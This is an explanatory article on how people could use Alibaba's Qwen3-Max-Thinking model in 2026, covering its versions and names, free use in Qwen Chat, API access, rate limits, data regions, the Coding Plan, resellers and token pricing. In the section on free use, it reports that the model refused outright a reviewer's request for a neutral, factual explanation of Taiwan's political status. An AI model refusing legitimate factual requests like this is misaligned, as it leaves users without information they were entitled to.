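# Pricing and access for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking in Qwen Chat and the API

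## What did Alibaba release in January 2026?

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company, released the large language model Qwen3-Max-Thinking on 26 January 2026. In the launch post, its cloud division, Alibaba Cloud, presented it as its flagship reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem in writing before answering. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reported the launch of the current flagship on 16 November 2026, and by the end of that month Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing* no longer listed the January model.

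Anyone could use Qwen3-Max-Thinking for free in Qwen Chat, Alibaba's chat service. Developers and companies that wanted it in their own software paid to use it through Model Studio, Alibaba Cloud's platform for using models. Alibaba Cloud's *Model list* of 16 February 2026 gave starting prices of $1.20 per million tokens sent to the model and $6.00 per million tokens it generated. A token is a short piece of text, and longer requests cost more. Alibaba did not release the model's weights, so customers could not run it on their own machines.

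### The Qwen team and the Max line

Qwen, short for Tongyi Qianwen, is Alibaba's family of AI models. It is developed by Tongyi Lab, an AI research institute within Alibaba Group that introduced itself to developers in its publication *The Tongyi Weekly* (2025). Launch posts are signed "Qwen Team", and the press mostly uses that name too.

The team made its reputation with models whose weights it gave away. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. Anyone who has them can run the model without opening an account or paying its maker for each request. In autumn 2025, for example, Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3-VL, a model for text and images, and Tongyi Lab told readers they could run it entirely on a personal device. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, has said that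 his company relied on Qwen's free models as a cheaper alternative to American ones.

Alibaba also sells commercial Qwen models in tiers. Qwen-Flash is the fast, cheap tier for simple jobs, and Qwen-Plus balances performance, speed and cost. Qwen-Max is the top tier, which Alibaba Cloud recommends for complex, multi-step tasks. Qwen3-Max-Thinking belongs to this tier, for which Alibaba had never released model weights.

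### Tokens, thinking mode and snapshots

Most of the confusion about this model's price and availability comes from a handful of terms.

An API lets one program send requests to another. For example, a shop's customer service software can send each customer's question to a model on Alibaba's servers and show the reply on the shop's website. Customers never open Qwen Chat, and Alibaba charges the shop for what its software sends and receives.

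That charge is based on tokens, the units of text that models read and write. A token can be a single character, a whole word or part of a long word. Alibaba Cloud's *Model usage* puts the average English word at about 1.3 tokens, so a million tokens is roughly 770,000 English words. Input tokens are those in the request, including any document the user attaches as text. Output tokens are those the model generates in reply.

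In thinking mode, the model writes out its reasoning before its answer. Alibaba bills the tokens in this reasoning, called reasoning tokens, as output. *Deep thinking*, an Alibaba Cloud guide for developers last updated on 4 February 2026, gives an example in which a user asks Qwen-Plus, the middle-tier model, "Who are you?" The request uses 11 input tokens, including some formatting. The customer also pays for 138 output tokens, of which 50 are reasoning and 88 are the answer.

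That example is mild because the developer had capped the reasoning at 50 tokens. The January model could generate up to 81,920 reasoning tokens for a single request.

A snapshot is a dated version of a model that does not change. Alibaba updates its models periodically, so a developer who asks for "qwen3-max" may get a newer version next month than today. Developers who have tested a product against the January 23 version and don't want its behavior to shift can ask for "qwen3-max-2026-01-23" for as long as Alibaba keeps it running.

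### From Qwen3-Max to the January release

The January release came almost five months after Alibaba put a preview of Qwen3-Max on Model Studio. The preview appeared on 5 September 2025, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Model lifecycle and updates*, a dated log of the platform's models. VentureBeat then described Qwen3-Max as the Qwen team's largest language model to date.

The official version followed later that month, as a snapshot dated 23 September. Alibaba had improved its programming and its use of outside tools. According to the launch post, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Max*, customers could use only an "Instruct" version, which answers directly and has no thinking mode. The same post introduced the name Qwen3-Max-Thinking for a reasoning version that was "still under active training" and that the team hoped to release "in the near future".

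Alibaba released a preview of the reasoning version on 3 November 2025, according to both its own log and Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3 Max Thinking (Preview)*. Tongyi Lab called it an early preview at an "intermediate stage" of training. It was available in Qwen Chat and through the API.

Alibaba had added this thinking mode to the September preview model, however, but not to the official release that followed. The 31 December 2025 edition of Alibaba Cloud's *Deep thinking* still lists the preview as the only Max model that could reason before answering. So for the last two months of 2025, developers who wanted the top tier had to choose between the official version, which was better at using tools, and the older preview, which had the thinking mode.

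In its log, Alibaba Cloud says the January snapshot merges thinking and non-thinking modes and performs better overall than the September version.

Alibaba publicly released Qwen3-Max-Thinking on 26 January 2026, although three different dates are in circulation. The Qwen team announced it that day on X, in a post that TestingCatalog reproduced, and Caixin's *Alibaba Sets Sights on ChatGPT and Gemini With New AI Model* (2026) gives the same date. Alibaba's log lists 27 January, probably because the release came "late on Monday" the 26th, as Song reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max-Thinking, targets top-tier AI reasoning performance*. The snapshot's name includes 23 January, which is best read as a version label.

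### One model, several names

The name Qwen3-Max-Thinking suggests a model separate from the ordinary Qwen3-Max. Alibaba had made such a split before, in July 2025, when it divided one of its large open models into a "thinking" model, which always reasons before answering, and an "instruct" model, which never does.

Alibaba's January 2026 release uses a single snapshot, qwen3-max-2026-01-23, for both thinking and non-thinking modes. Alibaba Cloud calls the thinking mode Qwen3-Max-Thinking in its model list. Developers choose the mode in each request by setting enable_thinking to true if they want the model to reason before answering, or false if they want it to answer immediately.

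Alibaba Cloud left thinking off by default for the Max models in the API. A program that requested the January snapshot without the setting to turn thinking on got direct answers, so its owner was not using Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The sample request in the launch post includes the setting.

Other organizations added to the confusion by treating the two modes of the same snapshot as two products. The Hong Kong Polytechnic University opened the model to its staff and students on 1 March 2026 and announced "two model variations", Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Qwen3-Max-Instruct, both dated 2026-01-23 (PolyU, 2026).

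The undated name, qwen3-max, referred to different versions depending on when and where a developer used it. Until January, it referred to the September version. By mid-February, Alibaba had switched it to the January snapshot for customers of its International service, which receives requests in Singapore, and its Mainland China service, which receives them in Beijing. Customers of its Global service, which receives requests in Virginia, still got the September version under that name, with no thinking mode.

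| Name | What it meant in early 2026 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | The January snapshot with thinking on |
| qwen3-max-2026-01-23 | The January snapshot in either mode; the name to use in the API |
| qwen3-max | The January or the September version, depending on the service |
| Qwen3-Max-Instruct | The September version; at PolyU, the January snapshot with thinking off |
| qwen3-max-preview | The preview of September 2025, with a thinking mode from November |

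### How Alibaba described the model

In its news article on the launch, which Alibaba Cloud republished, Alibaba said the model has over 1 trillion parameters. This matches what the team wrote about Qwen3-Max in September. Alibaba did not give an exact count, and it states in its model list that it does not disclose the parameter sizes of its commercial models. Nobody outside the company can check the figure without the weights.

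In its launch post, Alibaba also credits the model's gains partly to "scaling up model parameters". The September model already had more than 1 trillion parameters, and Alibaba gave the same round figure in January, so it is unclear whether the newer model is larger.

The September post describes Qwen3-Max as a "mixture of experts", a network with many specialized parts that saves computation by sending each token through only a few of them. Its initial training covered 36 trillion tokens. For the January version, the team put substantial additional computing power into reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts.

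The first of two features the company highlighted is what it calls adaptive tool use. Users of earlier versions had to pick a tool, such as web search, before each task. The new model selects tools itself during a conversation. It can look something up, draw on what it has stored about the user, or write and run code to do a calculation. Alibaba Cloud says the team first trained the model to use the tools, then trained it further on varied tasks with feedback from fixed rules and other models. Qwen Chat had search, memory and a code interpreter, while the API's thinking mode had web search, a code interpreter and a tool for extracting the content of web pages.

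The other feature is test-time scaling, which means spending more computation on a question while answering it. A common method is to have a model attempt the same problem many times in parallel and then combine the results. The Qwen team found that much of that work was redundant. Its alternative, called heavy mode, runs fewer attempts and works in rounds. After each round, the system extracts the useful conclusions and passes them to the next, so the model can concentrate on what is still unresolved. Some of the launch's benchmark results come from heavy mode, and an ordinary API request may not work the same way. Alibaba's sample request turns thinking on but contains no setting for heavy mode.

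Qwen3-Max-Thinking handled only text. *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)*, an article on the September release, describes Qwen3-Max as taking text in and giving text out, and that did not change in January. The model's context window, the limit on how much text it can deal with at one time, was 262,144 tokens, or around 200,000 English words. A developer who wanted to ask about a photograph or a scanned page had to call a different model. For this, Alibaba's guide recommended two of its models for reasoning about images, Qwen3-VL and QVQ.

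## How could people use the model free in Qwen Chat?

People could use Qwen3-Max-Thinking free by opening Qwen Chat in a web browser, choosing the model and typing a question. Qwen Chat showed the model's reasoning, then its answer. Alibaba charged by the token only for the API.

### The thinking button

The clearest description of the controls dates from the November 2025 preview. Users selected Qwen3-Max in the web chat and turned on the "Thinking" switch, according to *Alibaba has opened free access to the Qwen3-Max Thinking chatbot*, an article on the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua. The site took this from another outlet, which had relied on a Reddit community, so the description comes from early users, not Alibaba.

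When Alibaba released the finished model in January, Alibaba Cloud wrote in the launch post only that people could talk to the model in Qwen Chat and that it would use tools as needed. Alibaba did not explain the chat's controls at the time.

Amanda Caswell used the model for a full working day for Tom's Guide's *I replaced ChatGPT with Alibaba’s new reasoning model for a day*. She described two modes, a slower "thinking" mode for complex work and a faster one for simple requests. Users in January therefore probably had a switch much like the one in the preview. It is unclear what Alibaba called the switch, or whether thinking was on by default in a new chat. If it was off, as in the API, some people will have judged the reasoning model by answers it gave without reasoning.

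With thinking on, users could read the model's reasoning as well as its answer. The Chinese technology site 量子位 (QbitAI) tried the model as soon as it came out, and its testers followed the model's steps in a sidebar (*那个用半成品刷爆SOTA的Qwen3超大杯推理版,现在正式上线*, 2026). Caswell also watched the reasoning appear in real time.

One of Caswell's questions was a school problem about when and where two trains meet if they start 300 miles apart and head toward each other, one at 60 miles per hour and the other at 40. The model explained the principle and worked through the calculation. (The gap closes at 100 miles per hour, so the trains meet after three hours, 180 miles from where the faster one started.) Caswell found that seeing the steps made the answer easier to check. The problem is far too easy to test a flagship model, but the response is a fair example of what users could read.

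Reasoning also made responses slower. Tom's Guide lists this delay and the extra tokens used among the model's limitations, but only the delay affected people using Qwen Chat.

### Did the model decide for itself when to reason?

In January, Alibaba announced that Qwen3-Max-Thinking could choose tools automatically. Alibaba did not say that the model turned on its own reasoning when a task was complex, though the launch coverage can give that impression. A model that chooses its own tools could still need the user to turn thinking on.

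The Tom's Guide review comes closest to describing automatic reasoning. It reports that the model spends more computing time on hard tasks and mentions the two modes, but does not say that the model switched between them unprompted. Even when the user has turned thinking on, a model will often reason longer about a hard question than an easy one.

Alibaba did describe automatic reasoning a few weeks later, for a different model. In February 2026, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* introduced the next generation of Qwen and listed three modes that users could choose in Qwen Chat:

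- **Auto:** the model adapts how much it thinks, and can use tools including search and the code interpreter.
- **Thinking:** the model thinks deeply, for hard problems.
- **Fast:** the model answers at once and spends no tokens on thinking.

The confusion may come from Alibaba using the word "adaptive" for both the January model's use of tools and Qwen3.5's thinking, and from the Auto mode, which offered both through one button. Someone who first opened Qwen Chat in late February would have seen them together. Alibaba did not say whether the Auto mode also worked with Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

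### Search, memory and the code interpreter

The automatic choice of tools is much better documented. A language model only generates text, so it cannot open a web page or run a program. To use a tool, it writes a request, which the chat service carries out. The service then adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. In thinking mode this could happen in the middle of the reasoning, as TestingCatalog reported, so a search result could change what the model did next. The model could also use several tools for one question.

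Search gave the model information newer than its training data, and memory recalled facts about the user. The code interpreter ran short programs, which VentureBeat says the model wrote in Python. Its obvious use is for calculations, because a language model can make mistakes when it does arithmetic in words instead of running a program.

Testers at 量子位 gave the model a task that needed two of these tools. They asked which stocks had been affected by the sharp rise in memory chip prices, and for charts of the share prices. The sidebar showed the model collecting material from the web, then calling the code interpreter to analyze the data and draw the charts. In under a minute, the model produced a report on the causes of the price rise, the industries that gained and lost from it, and where the chip market might go next. 量子位's article does not say whether anyone checked the figures.

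Another of the site's examples shows more clearly how search and code work together. The model had to find the full text of a classical Chinese essay, *Zuiweng Ting Ji*, and replace every 也, a particle that ends many of its sentences, with 喵, the Chinese for "meow". It uses search to find the text and code to make the replacement. Using code is safer than having the model retype the essay, because the model might miss some instances.

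The site's testers also asked for a browser game in which players shoot balloons by pinching their fingers in front of a webcam, and they reported that it worked. The model handles only text, but it could make this game because the program it wrote processed the camera's pictures.

Alibaba Cloud said that search and memory reduced hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, and made replies more current and more personal. It published no hallucination rate. The closest evidence is in the launch post, which reports that the model scored 30.2 without tools and 49.8 with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Alibaba did not report a similar comparison for everyday chats.

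One of Caswell's daily frustrations with reasoning models was having to tell them when to search, run code or double-check a result, and this one did so without being told. She found it most useful for verifying facts and debugging code. In Alibaba Cloud's own later figures, though, the January model was much weaker than its successor, Qwen3.5, at longer jobs that depended on using tools well. Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored 18.8 on Tool Decathlon, a test of how well models work with tools, while Qwen3.5 scored 38.3. On BrowseComp, which tests finding information on the web, the scores were 53.9 and 69.0.

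Alibaba said it trained this skill with feedback from both rules and other models. Rules can score anything with a definite right answer, such as a calculation, but a research summary has no such answer, so another model has to judge its quality. Alibaba did not publish the tasks or the rules, name the judging models, or say whether the training discouraged needless searches. Such searches make chat users wait longer and add a separate fee for API customers.

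### Which apps carried the model

Alibaba's launch announcements name only Qwen Chat as a place where the public could use the model. 量子位 reported that the model was also free in the PC version of the Qianwen app, Alibaba's consumer assistant in China. The article also mentions a web version, and the address at the end is Qwen Chat's.

Alibaba's announcements do not confirm that the January model was available on phones. It may well have been, since dev.ua reported in November that the preview was available on the web and in a mobile app.

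By January, Alibaba had connected the Qianwen app to several of its other businesses, including the shopping site Taobao, the payment service Alipay and the map service Amap. The app's assistant could order goods as well as chat, but Alibaba did not say that Qwen3-Max-Thinking handled those orders.

### What "free" meant

Alibaba set no price for using the model in Qwen Chat and gave no end date for free use. The website dev.ua had described free access to the November preview as temporary, but Alibaba also kept later flagship models free in the chat, including Qwen3.7-Max in May 2026.

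People could probably ask Qwen3-Max-Thinking questions without an account. Tom's Guide says users had to log in to generate images and video, but mentions no such requirement for text. The images and videos must have come from other Alibaba models, since Qwen3-Max-Thinking produced only text.

Reports on Qwen3.7-Max disagree about whether people needed an account. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* lists one as a requirement. Hassann (2026), in *How to Use Qwen 3.7 for Free*, a guide written for the software tool Apidog, says that people could try the model as guests and that signing in gave them higher limits and a saved history. Both may be right if Alibaba changed the rules or let guests do less than signed-in users.

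Alibaba did not publish a message limit for the January model, but there almost certainly was one, because running a model of this size is expensive and free services normally restrict heavy users. In May, Hassann also found that Qwen Chat limited usage but Alibaba did not publish the numbers. Without them, users could not plan regular work around the free service.

Alibaba did not say whether Qwen Chat accepted conversations as long as the API's context window allowed, so the API's technical limits may not apply there. It also did not say whether the chat used heavy mode.

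Free features could also disappear from one model to the next. According to Hassann, Alibaba released a preview of Qwen3.7-Max in Qwen Chat with web search and the code interpreter turned off, and the model ran only in thinking mode. By November 2026, the newest flagship was Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba offered through Qwen Studio and other services, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum.

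When Caswell asked for a neutral, factual explanation of Taiwan's political status, including how different governments see it, the model refused outright. Tom's Guide attributes this to Chinese content policies. One refusal isn't enough to determine whether the model's training or a filter in the chat service was responsible. This matters to developers because the API might not have the same filter.

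### What Alibaba could do with conversations

Under Qwen Chat's privacy policy, Alibaba may use "de-identified user content" to improve its services, including its AI models. The *Alibaba Transparency Report*, in which the Stanford research center CRFM assesses how openly the company describes its models, quotes the policy. De-identifying content means removing details that point to a particular person, but an unpublished manuscript or business plan that someone pastes in can be sensitive even without a name attached.

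The policy allows Alibaba to train models on users' chats, but does not show that it trained any particular model on them. Alibaba has not said how much it relies on these chats. Stanford CRFM gave the company zero on two related questions: which data from its products it uses to build models, and how it tells users about this. CRFM acknowledged the Qwen Chat policy, but noted that Alibaba does not disclose which of its other products contribute data.

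Alibaba now sells API access through Qwen Cloud, which says it never uses customers' prompts or the models' replies to train or improve Qwen models. This is a firmer promise than free users get, so the API is the safer choice for confidential work, even for someone who would send only a few questions a day and could ask them for free in Qwen Chat.

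## How could developers and companies get access through the API?

Developers could call Qwen3-Max-Thinking directly through Model Studio and pay for the tokens they used. Alibaba Cloud also included the model in the Coding Plan, a monthly subscription for programmers. Resellers such as OpenRouter and Vercel passed requests on to Alibaba for customers who didn't want an Alibaba Cloud account.

### Signing up and sending a request

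In its launch post, Alibaba Cloud described the direct route, which came down to four steps:

1. Register an Alibaba Cloud account.
2. Activate Model Studio on that account.
3. Create an API key in the console, the website where customers manage the service. The key is a secret string of characters that identifies the account to bill.
4. Send a request with the key, the model name qwen3-max-2026-01-23, and enable_thinking set to true.

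Activation was free, according to Alibaba Cloud's *What is Model Studio*, and Alibaba billed customers hourly for their usage. New customers of the International service also got 1 million free tokens for each model, valid for 90 days after activation. At the starting prices, that allowance was worth $1.20 to $6.00, depending on the mix of input and output, which was enough to try the model but not to run a product on it.

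When the free tokens ran out, Alibaba began charging automatically unless the customer had turned on a setting named "Free quota only", which stopped the service instead. Alibaba also offered a daily text message when spending passed a chosen amount.

The enable_thinking setting in step 4 isn't part of OpenAI's standard request format, so developers using OpenAI's Python library had to put it in extra_body, a field for extra settings. Those writing in JavaScript or sending raw web requests could put it alongside the ordinary settings.

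The API returned the reasoning in a field named reasoning_content and the answer in one named content. A company could show its customers only the answer and keep the reasoning for its own checks. Older software that read only the content field would still work, but its owner would also be paying for the unread reasoning.

Developers could also stream the reply, receiving it piece by piece as the model generated it. Alibaba Cloud used streaming throughout its guide to thinking models because most of them supported only streaming. The launch post's example for the January model waited for the complete reply, which could take a while if the model reasoned at length.

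Alibaba has since renamed the platform QwenCloud outside mainland China and the Qianwen AI Platform within it, according to the guide *QwenCloud and Qianwen AI Platform (Qwen models)* for LiteLLM, software that connects programs to many companies' models.

### What compatibility with OpenAI and Anthropic saved

Alibaba accepted API requests in the same format as OpenAI, for which many developers had already written software. Alibaba Cloud says a developer moving an existing program to Model Studio needs to change only the API key, the web address that receives the requests, and the model name. For Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the developer also had to change the setting that turns thinking on.

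This saved developers from rewriting their code and made it easy to try the model or switch away from it. They still had to test the results, because instructions that work well with one model may work less well with another.

Alibaba's API also accepted requests in Anthropic's format, so programmers could use the model inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Claude Code runs in a terminal, where it can read and edit a project's files, and it normally sends its requests to Anthropic's Claude models. The launch post contains a short script that redirects those requests to Alibaba by changing the address, the key and two model names, one for the main model and one for a small, fast model. The script uses the January model for both, so minor jobs that Claude Code would normally send to a cheap model went to Alibaba's most expensive tier.

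Model Studio's keys work only in the region where the customer created them, but the launch post's Python example uses the Singapore address and its Claude Code script uses the Beijing one. A developer with a Singapore key who copied both would probably have found that only the Python example worked.

The script also leaves out the setting that turns thinking on, and it is unclear whether Claude Code's own requests supplied it.

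### How much text the model could handle

The February model list from Alibaba Cloud gives these limits for a single request, in tokens:

| Limit | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | 262,144 | 262,144 |
| Input | 258,048 | 258,048 |
| Reasoning | 81,920 | None |
| Answer | 32,768 | 65,536 |

In thinking mode, the answer limit is about 25,000 English words. Turning thinking off doubles it.

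A request could not reach all of these limits at once. Vercel's *Qwen 3 Max Thinking* explains that the input and the reply share the context window. A request with the longest possible input therefore left only 4,096 tokens for the reasoning and answer together. To leave room for the longest reasoning and the longest answer, a developer had to keep the input to 147,456 tokens, or about 113,000 words, the length of a long book. A company that wanted careful reasoning about a set of contracts longer than that would have had to split it up.

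Vercel gives a lower limit of 65,536 tokens for the whole reply, including reasoning, for customers who used the model through its service. This matches Alibaba's answer limit with thinking off, so Vercel may have used the figure for the wrong mode. If Vercel enforced this limit, its customers could not get the longest reasoning that Alibaba allowed.

### How many requests a customer could send

In the International service, Alibaba also limited each account's use of the model to 600 requests and 1 million tokens per minute, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Rate limits* (2026). The limits covered all the keys on an account, so creating more keys did not raise them.

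For a reasoning model, the token limit matters more than the request limit. Suppose a typical request has 2,000 input tokens and the model generates 8,000 tokens of reasoning and answer. Each request then uses 10,000 tokens, so the customer reaches the token limit after 100 requests in a minute, far below the 600 requests allowed. That is plenty for a small company, but a popular app with thousands of people asking questions at the same time could quickly exceed it.

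Alibaba could also enforce the limits by the second, which works out to 10 requests per second, so a sudden burst could fail even if the customer had sent few other requests that minute. Requests over the limit failed, and the limit usually reset within a minute. Alibaba advised customers to spread requests out and keep a second model as a backup. Customers who could wait for results could submit work in batches, which were exempt from these limits.

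In mainland China, rate limits depended on which model name a customer used. Customers who called qwen3-max could send 30,000 requests and use 5 million tokens per minute, while those who called the dated January snapshot had the same limits as International customers. In February both names led to the same model, so a large Chinese customer had to choose between a version that would not change and 50 times as many requests. For International customers, both names had the same limits.

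Alibaba Cloud said it typically keeps a snapshot running for one month after releasing the next, so choosing the snapshot did not guarantee long-term access to the same version either.

### Where Alibaba stored and processed the data

Customers chose among several deployment modes, which determined where Alibaba received their requests, stored their data and ran the model. Storage and processing could be in different places. In February 2026, Alibaba Cloud offered four modes:

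| Mode | Requests and storage | Processing | Qwen3-Max-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| International | Singapore | Worldwide, except mainland China | Yes |
| Global | Virginia, US | Worldwide | No |
| US | Virginia, US | US only | No |
| Mainland China | Beijing | Mainland China only | Yes |

The Global mode was the easiest to misread because its qwen3-max had the same starting price as in Singapore but was still the September version. The only Max model with a thinking mode there was the older preview. The US mode had no Max model, so a company that needed to keep its data in the United States had to use Qwen-Plus or Qwen-Flash.

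The International mode could also cause trouble for a company with rules about data location. Alibaba stored the data in Singapore but could process it in any country where it had suitable computers, except mainland China. This did not satisfy a rule that data must stay in a single country, such as Singapore, though it did satisfy a rule against processing in mainland China.

In February, only the Mainland China mode stored and processed data for the January model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, within a single jurisdiction. A European hospital or an American bank required to keep both storage and processing in its own jurisdiction could not have used the model through Alibaba's API.

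By April, Alibaba Cloud had added an EU mode, which stored data in Frankfurt and processed it only within the EU, and a Hong Kong mode, which stored and processed data in Hong Kong. It listed the January snapshot in both modes, with the same limits of 600 requests and 1 million tokens per minute. The US mode still had no Max model.

### The Coding Plan

Programmers who wanted a fixed bill could subscribe to the Coding Plan. It covered use inside programming tools such as Claude Code, Cline and Alibaba's own Qwen Code. In early February it included just two models, the January snapshot and qwen3-coder-plus, a model specialized in programming. Alibaba Cloud's *Coding Plan* (2026) listed two versions of the subscription:

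| | Lite | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Price per month | $10 | $50 |
| Requests per 5 hours | 1,200 | 6,000 |
| Requests per week | 9,000 | 45,000 |
| Requests per month | 18,000 | 90,000 |

Someone who used every request would have paid about $0.0006 for each, on either version. Hardly anyone could have used them all, because Alibaba allowed the plan only for interactive work by one person and prohibited automated scripts, use in a company's own software, and account sharing. A Pro subscriber working 22 eight-hour days a month would have needed to make more than 4,000 requests a day, or about 8 a minute.

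A single question uses several requests because the coding tool calls the model repeatedly as it reads files, edits them and checks the result. Alibaba Cloud estimated 5 to 10 requests for a simple question and 10 to 30 or more for a complex job. At 10 to 20 requests per question, 90,000 requests would cover 4,500 to 9,000 questions.

The Pro plan cost less than paying by the token for anyone who would otherwise have spent more than $50 a month on tokens. Suppose an average call has 10,000 input tokens, mostly code, and 1,000 output tokens. At the API's starting prices that costs 1.8 cents, so $50 would buy around 2,800 calls, or 140 to 280 questions at 10 to 20 calls each. A full-time programmer could easily ask that many in a month, so the plan was a good deal for regular users even if they stayed far below its usage limit.

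It came with several restrictions:

- **Tools:** the model could not use its built-in web search, web page extractor or code interpreter. Programmers had to connect other tools instead.
- **Data location:** Alibaba ran the model worldwide and warned subscribers that their data would cross borders.
- **Keys:** the plan had its own key and address. A subscriber who entered the ordinary ones by mistake paid by the token on top of the subscription.
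- **Refunds:** there were none.

Subscribers who copied Alibaba's sample settings for OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, probably got answers without the thinking mode. The settings label the model "qwen3-max-thinking" but set "reasoning" to false and use the maximum reply length for when thinking is turned off.

According to Alibaba Cloud's *Coding Plan overview* (2026), Alibaba closed Lite to new subscribers on 20 March 2026. This raised the lowest price for new subscribers from $10 to $50. Existing Lite subscribers could still renew at that point, but Alibaba ended renewals in the mainland China edition on 13 April.

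The January model also became less prominent. By the end of March the plan had eight models, including some from other Chinese companies, and Qwen3-Max was not among the four Alibaba recommended. Qwen Cloud's *AI coding subscriptions* still listed it in May. By November the mainland edition no longer included it. That edition cost 200 yuan a month, and demand was so high that Alibaba released a limited number of places each morning.

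Alibaba promises not to train models on data from customers of the ordinary API, but it makes no such promise for the mainland edition. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Coding plan overview*, subscribers authorize Alibaba to use their inputs and the model's outputs to improve the service and its models. They can withdraw this permission only if they stop using the plan, and the withdrawal does not cover data they have already sent.

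The international overviews from March and May do not list this clause among their conditions. That is weak evidence that international subscribers had better terms, since the clause could be in the full terms of service. A company with valuable source code had good reason to read the full terms before letting its programmers subscribe, or to pay by the token instead.

### Buying through OpenRouter and Vercel

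OpenRouter and Vercel sell access to models from many companies through one account and one bill. Vercel's *Qwen 3 Max Thinking now available on AI Gateway* said developers needed no account with any other provider. A company that already used one of these services could try the model by changing little more than the model name.

| Seller | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
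|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud, International | $1.20 | $6.00 |
| Vercel | $1.20 | $6.00 |
| OpenRouter, June 2026 | $0.78 | $3.90 |

Vercel matched Alibaba's starting prices and also charged more for longer requests. It gave users who had never made a payment $5 of credit every 30 days. OpenRouter listed *Qwen3 Max Thinking* at 35% off, and its prices were exactly 35% below Alibaba's. It did not explain who paid for the discount. A developer who needed only the model and had no contract with Alibaba could save about a third by buying through OpenRouter.

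Customers who bought access through a reseller still sent their data to Alibaba. OpenRouter had only one provider for this model and forwarded every request to it. Vercel also had only one, Alibaba, and required customers to accept Alibaba Cloud's terms and privacy policies. Neither service could switch to another provider if that provider failed, as they can with many other models.

Resellers' descriptions also need checking against Alibaba's. Vercel lists memory among the tools the model uses on its own, but Alibaba listed that tool only for Qwen Chat. Developers who wanted the model to remember users between sessions would have had to build that feature themselves.

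OpenRouter announced that it would deprecate the model on 9 October 2026 and recommended Qwen3.8 Max as a replacement. Vercel still listed the model on 5 December, after Alibaba had dropped it from its own price list, but the listing doesn't prove that requests still worked.

### A university that used it

An institution could offer Qwen3-Max-Thinking to people without requiring them to create API keys, as the Hong Kong Polytechnic University did. From March 2026, its staff and students could choose the model in PolyU GenAI, the university's AI app, which sent their requests to Alibaba's platform. The university also added the model to "Model as a Judge", a preview feature of its Deep Research tool.

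PolyU gave each user a monthly allowance of credits instead of charging money. Its *Qwen3-Max (2026-01-23)* (2026) lists rates of 0.359 credits per thousand input tokens and 1.434 per thousand output tokens, including reasoning, with higher rates for long requests. In the university's example, a user gets 1,850 credits a month. If a typical question took 1,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens, that would cover about 245 questions. Users could carry forward up to six months' worth of unused credits, which suited students who needed the model mostly around deadlines.

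The rates also suggest that the university was using Alibaba's mainland China service. They have the same digits as Alibaba's dollar prices for mainland China, which were much lower than its International prices, and PolyU names the supplier as Bailian, the platform's Chinese name. If one credit was worth a tenth of a cent, the university was passing on the mainland price exactly, and 1,850 credits were worth $1.85.

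In that case, Alibaba was probably storing and processing the university's requests in mainland China. Alibaba's list of deployment modes two weeks before the launch had no Hong Kong option. Staff with confidential research would have needed to know where the data went, but the university did not say in its announcement.

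## What did $1.20 and $6.00 per million tokens cover?

The $1.20 covered input and the $6.00 covered output, including reasoning. These prices applied only to International requests with up to about 32,000 input tokens. Longer requests cost two to two and a half times as much per token, and web searches cost extra.

### The three price tiers

Alibaba Cloud's price list of February 2026 had three tiers:

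| Input tokens in the request | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 32K | $1.20 | $6.00 |
| Over 32K, up to 128K | $2.40 | $12.00 |
| Over 128K, up to 252K | $3.00 | $15.00 |

*Qwen 3 Max Thinking Benchmarks and Analysis* (2026), from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, listed the same prices three days after the launch but gave the upper limit as 256K.

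In English, 32K tokens is about 25,000 words and 128K is about 100,000. So everyday questions fell in the lowest tier, but a request that included a whole book or a large software project could reach the higher ones.

Alibaba Cloud charges one tier's price for every token in a request, based on the total input, according to a price list from September 2026. In its example, a request with 100K input tokens falls in the second tier, so the customer pays the second-tier price for all of them, including the first 32K.

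The length of the input also determined the price per output token. Someone who sent a long document paid more per token for the reasoning and the answer, even if the answer was one sentence. The length of the output didn't affect the rate, so a short question that led to 80,000 tokens of reasoning stayed in the lowest tier.

### How reasoning affected the bill

The cost of a request, before any tool fees, was:

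**Cost = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) ÷ 1,000,000**

The output tokens here cover both the reasoning and the answer. Alibaba's price list labels the output column "CoT + output", where CoT stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning.

Take a request with 2,000 input tokens, or about 1,500 words, for which the model generates 8,000 tokens of reasoning and a 1,000-token answer:

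| Part | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2,000 | $1.20 | $0.0024 |
| Reasoning | 8,000 | $6.00 | $0.0480 |
| Answer | 1,000 | $6.00 | $0.0060 |
| **Total** | **11,000** | | **$0.0564** |

Reasoning makes up 85% of this bill. With thinking off and an answer of the same length, the request would have cost $0.0084. The price per token was the same in both modes, but thinking made the request almost seven times as expensive. The proportions in the example are realistic, since 79 million of the 86 million output tokens in Artificial Analysis' tests were used for reasoning.

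Customers could estimate the cost of the input before sending it by using Alibaba's tokenizer, a program that splits text into tokens on the developer's own computer. Alibaba Cloud's *Billing for models* warned that this count might differ slightly from Alibaba's own. Customers couldn't count the reasoning tokens in advance because the model hadn't generated them yet.

In the lowest tier, the longest reasoning that Alibaba allowed cost 49 cents. The 2,000-token request above could have cost less than a cent if the model answered briefly, or 69 cents if it used its full allowance for reasoning and answer. Without tools, the most expensive possible request cost $2.16, with 147,456 input tokens and the longest reasoning and answer allowed.

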